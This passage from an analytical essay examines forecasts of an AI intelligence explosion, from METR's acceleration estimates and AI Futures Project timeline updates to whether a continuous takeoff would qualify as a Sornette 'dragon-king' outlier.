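| 95% | 20 | 3 months |

The speed doubles after 30 months, leaving another 30 months before the blow-up, as the formula predicts. But the automated share gives much earlier warning. After a year it has risen from zero to 20 per cent, and an assessor could already extrapolate the trend, while the 25 per cent gain in speed might be hard to distinguish from noise. If AI also helped to automate the remaining tasks, the share would rise faster and the warning time would be shorter.

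The calculation probably exaggerates both the delay and the explosion. A reader of Kwa's note on Anthropic's code output applied the same logic to programming. If other work takes half of researchers' time and strictly limits how much code they can use, even instant coding can only double code output. Anthropic's output rose eightfold, so either the limit was not strict, AI also sped up the other work, or much of the extra code was not useful. But researchers cannot control some delays. If waiting for experiments took a fifth of every project and AI could not shorten it, research could never go more than five times as fast as it would without AI.

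### Delays between the signal and the alarm

Growth averaged over a year describes the middle of that year, so METR's figure was about six months old when the measurement period ended. METR published it on 5 November 2026, about seven months after the April midpoint. By then, about 11 of the 18 months were left if m is 1.9, and about two of the nine if m is 2.8.

The same day, METR judged in its review of Anthropic's August risk report that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. This judgment came almost four months later. People inside a company can learn of an acceleration sooner, but they may have reasons not to announce it.

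Outsiders who see only released models face a longer delay. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence against a one-time jump at Mythos came from Anthropic's unreleased models. After redaction, the public had only the index, whose interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to blow-up dates 23 months apart. The evidence that METR found more informative might have narrowed this range.

Measurement may also get worse as AI improves. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that research-related capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If the errors in the earlier example doubled, the year-long comparison would need an 85 per cent rise to give a clear signal, and its warning time would shrink from about 23 months to about nine.

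Long generation times delay the signal too, because an improvement in AI research appears in the index only after someone has trained and tested the next model. If a cycle takes six months, an 18-month warning covers only three new models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a related danger, that bigger jumps in capability per release would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. But if cycles cannot get shorter, the loop cannot reach a singularity, so long generation times can also postpone the blow-up.

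### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecasts test how much warning a detailed model gives. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. They had looked for alternatives to METR's time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. They favoured coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. They estimated how quickly the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 was doubling and extended that trend.

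The August forecasts by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went wrong within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated from METR's figures that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of the forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The update put Anthropic five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*.

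According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a small speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's second period had begun in October 2025, so much of the acceleration had probably already happened when the August forecast came out. The forecasters had failed to detect a change that was under way, which is a more basic problem than failing to predict one.

The forecasters now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI so good at research that a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

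They reached their dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
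| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates span well over a year, although every method forecasts the same event from similar evidence. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows AI to speed up later research, an effect that the research-taste, task-share and labour-uplift trends leave out. The labour-uplift trend depends on staff members' estimates of their own speed-up, which may be too optimistic, but the forecasters also think an exponential curve may rise too slowly.

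The third row shows how much the forecast depends on when the acceleration began. The date is December 2027 if staff reports of earlier uplift are accurate, but July 2027 if AI was giving no meaningful help a year ago. The full model also gave a later date when the forecasters required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November.

The warning-time formula gives a little over 14 months before a blow-up if the speed-up rises from 1.2 in May to 1.7 six months later. If the May figure had been 1.0, the formula would give less than nine months. An assessor therefore needs a good estimate of past speed-ups as well as the current one.

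The methods' rough agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be, because some of them share sources. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than any other source. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of the year. That extrapolation uses Anthropic's automation data, as does the fourth row of the table.

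### Cotra's extrapolation and Davidson's toy model

Cotra reaches a similar date with a simpler argument. If AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and better AI makes them faster still, the acceleration compounds. Her "naive extrapolation" then gives superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. The hyperbola with m = 1.9 blows up in October 2027, but the two dates are not independent because both start from METR's finding that the pace has roughly doubled. Neither calculation shows that the acceleration will compound.

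As Lifland and colleagues report it, Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning that improvements in AI software keep accelerating without more computing power. They infer that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive sometime in 2027. An assessor can't use "about a year" as an overall forecast without also estimating how likely a software-only singularity is.

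Davidson himself is less certain of that condition than the date might suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and asks what METR's evidence says about each:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because labour appears to have grown quickly while the index rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
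- **More labour produces more total research effort.** The evidence counts against the view that labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.
- **More effort produces better AI.** This link looks a bit stronger, since some of the faster progress probably came from research becoming easier.

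The second link is the weak point because Anthropic's training compute continued to grow during METR's study, while a software-only singularity must continue when compute is fixed. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than it seemed before the report, but that "it could still go either way". Estimating a blow-up date requires evidence both that AI research will be automated early and that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

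### Objections to a 2027 date

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became more doubtful. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that was superhuman at AI research might still need data from other fields to outperform experts there, and gathering that data could be slow. So METR's result is weak evidence about the time between a superhuman AI researcher and general superintelligence. This is a good reason not to treat the two dates as nearly the same, though it doesn't provide an estimate of the gap.

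Another objection is that the reported 12-fold labour uplift came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff chose emoji reactions. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

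In the warning-time formula, a rise by a factor of 1.12 over 16 months would leave about 11 years before the blow-up. But the survey compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. It also covered a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly above 1.3. The trade-off questions are probably better than asking people for a multiple, because respondents have to consider what they would give up, but the answers are still guesses about a hypothetical choice.

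Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up even though its reported research automation looks weaker than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research were decisive, the company with less of that help should have fallen further behind. However, we can't tell from public models how far apart the companies' internal models are.

Other observers moved their forecasts earlier without treating 2027 as the most likely date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates greatly, and advises against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or only if they happen later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who had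 expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, as reported in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

### What an assessor can state

In December 2026, an assessor could say that if Anthropic's progress is hyperbolic, METR's interval puts the blow-up between January 2027 and December 2028, leaving between one month and two years of warning. Using the estimate for all developers would extend the range to August 2029. The assessor should add that the rise may have been a single step, or may continue more slowly than a hyperbola, and that in either case there is no blow-up date. Nobody has good grounds for assigning precise probabilities to any of these.

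Each date in the range is also a deadline for a regime change, which could come sooner. World population growth, for example, peaked about 60 years before the singularity in the 1960 formula. An assessor who waited for a precise blow-up date could miss the change.

The most useful thing to measure next would be whether Anthropic's pace has risen again. If the blow-up were due in October 2027, the index would grow about 1.7 times as fast between October 2026 and April 2027 as in the previous six months, compared with about 1.3 times as fast if it were due in December 2028. If the earlier rise was a single step, the pace would not change.

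To detect a 1.7-fold rise over periods this short, METR would need measurement errors about a fifth smaller than in the earlier example. Scores from many internal models could help if METR used the same benchmarks and analysis throughout. Anthropic would also have to disclose how much compute it used for experiments, so METR could check whether extra chips explained the rise. If METR did find a 1.7-fold rise in April 2027, and compute did not explain it, the hyperbola would leave about six months before the blow-up.

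## Deciding whether a continuous takeoff is a dragon-king

If AI capability followed a smooth hyperbola, an analyst could predict the takeoff from the curve. Smooth growth can still qualify as a dragon-king, although most of Sornette's examples are more abrupt, such as a market crash or the rupture of a stressed material. Sornette and Ouillon describe a study of 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s, in which a few papers had far more citations than a power law fitted to the others would predict. Citations to these few grew strongly and steadily, whereas most papers gained citations largely by chance.

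The definition of a dragon-king has three parts: outlying size, a distinct mechanism and some predictability. A takeoff could meet one and fail another.

### Speeds along a pure hyperbola

An analyst can measure the speed of progress, dA/dt, at regular intervals and treat each measurement as an event. If A follows a pure hyperbola, even the fastest speeds are not outliers.

Let τ be the time left until the blow-up date. The growth rate is 1/((p − 1)τ), which makes capability proportional to τ^(−1/(p−1)). Speed is capability multiplied by the growth rate, so

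dA/dt ∝ τ^(−p/(p−1))

The speed exceeds a level v whenever τ is smaller than a value proportional to v^(−(p−1)/p). Regular measurements are evenly spread over τ, so

share of measurements above v ∝ v^(−(p−1)/p)

This is a power-law tail with exponent (p−1)/p. It is a special case of a rule that Sornette used in *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* to explain a power law in changes to hospital waiting lists. Other researchers had taken that power law as a sign that the lists regulated themselves, but Sornette showed that dividing by a number that is sometimes close to zero is enough to produce a power law.

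The table shows a hyperbola with p = 2 that starts 100 years before its blow-up.

| Years left | Capability | Speed (gain per year) | Share of the 100 years at this speed or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Speeds a hundred times higher are ten times rarer, right up to the blow-up. Pisarenko and Sornette's outlier test also does not flag the last speed as unusual. If an analyst takes ten yearly measurements and the last comes a year before the blow-up, about 48 per cent of samples would have a largest value at least that extreme by chance. The last measurement would have to fall within about 18 days of the blow-up to pass their threshold for a dragon-king. Both results hold for any growth exponent above 1.

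With p = 1.1, the tail exponent is only 0.09, so a speed a thousand times higher is less than twice as rare. Hardly any speed would seem too large to fit the tail. Measuring percentage growth rates instead of speeds changes the exponent to 1 for any p, but the fastest growth still lies on the tail.

All these exponents are 1 or less, so the distribution has no finite average. Sornette and Ouillon point out that earthquake energies have the same property, and that their power law must therefore end somewhere, because the Earth is finite. The growth law for AI would also have to fail before the blow-up date. If a minimum generation time then held the growth rate at a ceiling for several years, those years would form a hump at the top of the distribution. An outlier test might flag the hump, but the hump would only reflect how long the fast period lasted.

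### Sweeping towards an instability

Sornette (1994), in *Sweeping of an instability*, gave a related explanation for many power laws in physics. Something slowly pushes a system towards a point where the whole system becomes unstable. The fluctuations grow as the system gets closer, and those recorded over the entire approach together follow a power law. He argued that a notable share of the studies claiming to observe self-organised criticality had observed this instead.

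*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes a sand pile that gets steeper as someone adds grains. R₀ is the average number of further grains that each rolling grain dislodges. The average avalanche has 10 grains when R₀ is 0.9 and 100 grains when R₀ is 0.99. Once R₀ exceeds 1, an avalanche may continue until the whole pile has slid. As the pile steepens through this point, the smaller avalanches follow a power law, but the landslides that flatten the pile form a separate hump in the size distribution, near the largest possible size. Bouchaud identifies this hump with Sornette's dragon-kings.

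In this account, the run-up lies on the tail and the system-wide event at the end lies beyond it, just as small cracks in a loaded material lie on the tail and the final rupture lies beyond it. The calculation for the hyperbola covers only a run-up, so it can't rule out a dragon-king at the end.

For AI, an avalanche would be a burst of progress in which one advance leads to others, and R₀ would be the average number of further advances each one makes possible. If automation pushed R₀ above 1, a takeoff would correspond to a landslide that flattens the pile. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody has measured R₀ for AI research, and advances may overlap too much to separate into bursts.

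### If the loop switches on partway

The hyperbola's tail fits its early growth because both follow the same law. If AI capability instead grows exponentially for a long time before the self-improvement loop takes over, the early growth law will not fit the tail.

Percentage growth is a better measure here than absolute speed, which is higher every year under any exponential growth. In Kendiukhov's two-phase illustration, AI capability multiplies by 1.59 in each of the ten years before AI takes over its own design, by 1.9 in the following year, and by 7.1 in the year after that. The last figure is far outside the earlier distribution, which has no spread in the model and would have only moderate spread in real data.

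The record of AI progress looks more like this case than like a long hyperbola. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown steadily for a decade, by about fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about threefold. They also think the automation of AI research has only just begun. If automation multiplied the growth rate severalfold, later years would stand out clearly from the earlier trend.

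The published evidence so far shows the pace roughly doubling at one company, and a new training method could explain part of that. The increase is also much smaller than in Kendiukhov's second year, when the growth rate averages more than four times its earlier value.

The two cases also differ in how much warning they give. If growth follows a pure hyperbola, the curve implies a date for the takeoff, but the takeoff is not an outlier. It is an outlier if the loop switches on partway, and then the earlier curve gives no sign of it. Such a takeoff could still be predictable if the warning came from the mechanism instead of the curve.

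### Choosing the peers

Whether an event is an outlier depends on the events an analyst compares it with. Seismologists found a surplus of large earthquakes when they studied the area around a single large fault. Others replied that the surplus disappears when the data cover a whole region, as Sornette acknowledges. AI has a similar problem, because METR found a smaller acceleration when it included models from all developers.

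The table gives four possible sets of peers for a takeoff.

| Peers | Measure of size | Would a takeoff stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years on the same hyperbola | Speed or growth rate | No |
| Years before the loop switched on | Growth rate | Yes, if the rise is large enough |
| Past technologies | Rate of improvement | Probably, but AI may stand out without a takeoff |
| Past catastrophes | Deaths or financial losses | Unknown |

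Improving much faster than past technologies is weak evidence of a self-improvement loop. Computing power per dollar has improved by about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues, which is unusually fast for a technology. Over ten years, that rate compounds to a factor of 58, whereas a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency compounds to 59,000. AI software already improves much faster than hardware, but most of its gain came from many small improvements over a period when people did nearly all of the research. A proper comparison would also need rates for dozens of technologies, measured in the same way.

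An AI catastrophe could be the worst in history without being a statistical outlier, because the size distributions of past catastrophes can have such heavy tails that almost no event lies beyond them. Sornette shows a distribution of war intensities with a tail exponent of about 0.4, so a war a thousand times as intense is only about 16 times as rare. The eruption of Lake Toba about 73,000 years ago produced 2,800 cubic kilometres of material, almost 19 times as much as Mount Tambora in 1815, yet Sornette and Ouillon report that it still lies on the power law for eruptions.

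Whether a catastrophe counts as an outlier also depends on which catastrophes the fit includes. Sornette and Ouillon report that Janczura and Weron found this for insurance losses between 1990 and 2004, as well as for share prices. The two largest insurance losses were outliers only when the fit covered all the losses.

We can place a takeoff in a distribution of catastrophes only once we can estimate the damage it would do. Growth in capability does not measure that damage, since a hundredfold gain might kill no one and misuse of a much less capable system could cause many deaths.

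Even with well-chosen peers, there may be only one takeoff. Evidence from markets is stronger because it concerns how often extreme events occur. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* puts extreme financial drawdowns at 10 to 100 times the frequency expected from smaller ones. Nobody can calculate such a ratio from a single event. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes instead of one big step, in which case an analyst would first have to decide which changes count as the event.

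### Is self-improvement a distinct mechanism?

A takeoff that lies on the tail could still qualify because of its mechanism. Sornette and Ouillon accept that some dragon-kings, such as hurricanes, do not stand out in a plot of sizes. The sizes of ordinary rainfall events follow a power law up to a point. Larger events are rarer than the power law predicts because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. Hurricanes don't exceed the power law either, but they draw energy from the warm sea and can sustain themselves for weeks, while ordinary cloud clusters soon fall apart. Researchers who identified hurricanes by separate criteria found that these storms greatly increased the probability of the largest events.

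There is a good case that self-improving AI would be just as distinct. Earlier technologies helped people invent, but people still did the inventing. A steam engine could not design a better steam engine. Tadepalli sets a clear boundary for AI by requiring that, in an explosion, the loop accelerates progress "even with no growth in compute or human researchers".

Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, proposes looking for this kind of change in political crises. He aims to detect when the mechanism producing events has changed, and argues that extending past trends is not enough to do this. By that standard, a loop that becomes self-sustaining is a much better dragon-king candidate than hyperbolic growth that has followed one law all along.

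One argument against calling a continuous takeoff a dragon-king is that technology has contributed to its own growth for a very long time. Kremer's model of population already contains such a feedback loop, and AI labour only takes the place of the growing population in it. Engineers have also used computers to design better computers for decades, and Tadepalli notes that some version of the AI loop already operates. If the same feedback produces both small and large gains, a takeoff may be just the largest of these gains.

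Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also emphasise continuity. They expect artificial general intelligence to act mainly as an "endogenous amplifier" that arises within human society and intensifies its existing conflicts. The internal origin fits the dragon-king label, because Sornette introduced it partly to separate such events from outliers caused by outside shocks. But amplifying old conflicts is not obviously a new mechanism, which counts against the label. They also focus on institutions and say little about whether AI research would accelerate.

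A long-standing feedback can still produce a dragon-king, because a familiar process can behave differently beyond a threshold. In the rat experiment, for example, the very large seizures formed a separate group only at high doses. In a model of cities that Sornette and Ouillon describe, larger cities attract people more strongly. Above a critical strength of attraction, a substantial share of the population ends up in the largest city, while the sizes of the other cities still follow a power law.

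For AI, the threshold would be Tadepalli's boundary. We can't conclude from METR's measurements that the loop has crossed it, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing. So a distinct mechanism is plausible but unproven.

### A foreseen event with no known date

A takeoff would not be a black swan in Taleb's sense, because researchers have discussed the possibility since Good's 1965 argument. But being foreseeable is not enough to make it a dragon-king, because people can also expect very large events eventually under an ordinary power law.

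Dragon-kings do not have to be predictable in every respect. Sornette and Ouillon describe a model of rock under stress in which an analyst who knows how conditions are changing can predict when the final rupture will happen, but not how large it will be.

AI's case is similar to the rock's, but the date is less certain. A hyperbola gives a blow-up date but no usable size, because it reaches infinity on that date, and we can't tell from that how far capability will rise before the growth law fails. The dates calculated from METR's interval span almost two years, and there may be no blow-up. So a takeoff is somewhat predictable, though much less than Cavalcante and colleagues' circuits were.

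### Published uses of the label for AI

No published study seems to apply a dragon-king test to AI progress. The nearest use in machine learning is in *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026), which calls sudden failures during language model pretraining dragon-kings. They often occur early, while the model's weights are still changing in large steps, and accuracy drops sharply. The paper describes them as predictable and avoidable with suitable training settings. These failures are setbacks within a single training run, so they provide no evidence about a takeoff.

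Sornette himself has applied the label to AI, but informally. In an interview for Peter Hinssen's *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, he names three dragon-kings:

- A financial crash after excessive investment in AI. He is certain that it is close but gives no date.
- An economic payoff, one or two decades later, as people find uses for the data centres and knowledge left behind.
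- A change in humanity's role once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet.

The crash is the easiest to test, because markets have many smaller falls to compare it with. The payoff shows that Sornette also applies the label to events that aren't disasters. Only the change in humanity's role resembles a takeoff. Sornette places a "singularity" around 2050, give or take twenty years, a margin twice as wide as the one he and Johansen gave in 2001. He describes it as a change of pace, not a catastrophe. He doesn't provide a population of similar events to compare it with, or a test of whether it is an outlier.

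The claim that an AI takeoff would be a dragon-king is therefore an inference from separate bodies of research on extreme events, growth theory and AI progress.

### The version that survives

A continuous takeoff would be a dragon-king relative to earlier AI progress if AI research became self-sustaining after a long period of roughly exponential progress, and growth rates then rose far above their earlier range. Hyperbolic growth alone is not enough, because it does not guarantee an outlying size. A takeoff that met these conditions would have both a distinct mechanism and an outlying size, and an assessor who tracked AI's share of research might get some warning. Each condition is possible, but none has good enough evidence yet to apply the label in advance.

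A takeoff could also cause dragon-kings in other systems, even if AI capability itself followed a smooth curve with no outliers. Sornette and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up decisions and tie economic, political and social systems more closely together. In Sornette's phase diagram, stronger coupling makes system-wide events more likely. A market crash or a wave of infrastructure failures would have a measurable cost and could be compared with many smaller events of the same kind, so the usual tests for dragon-kings would apply.
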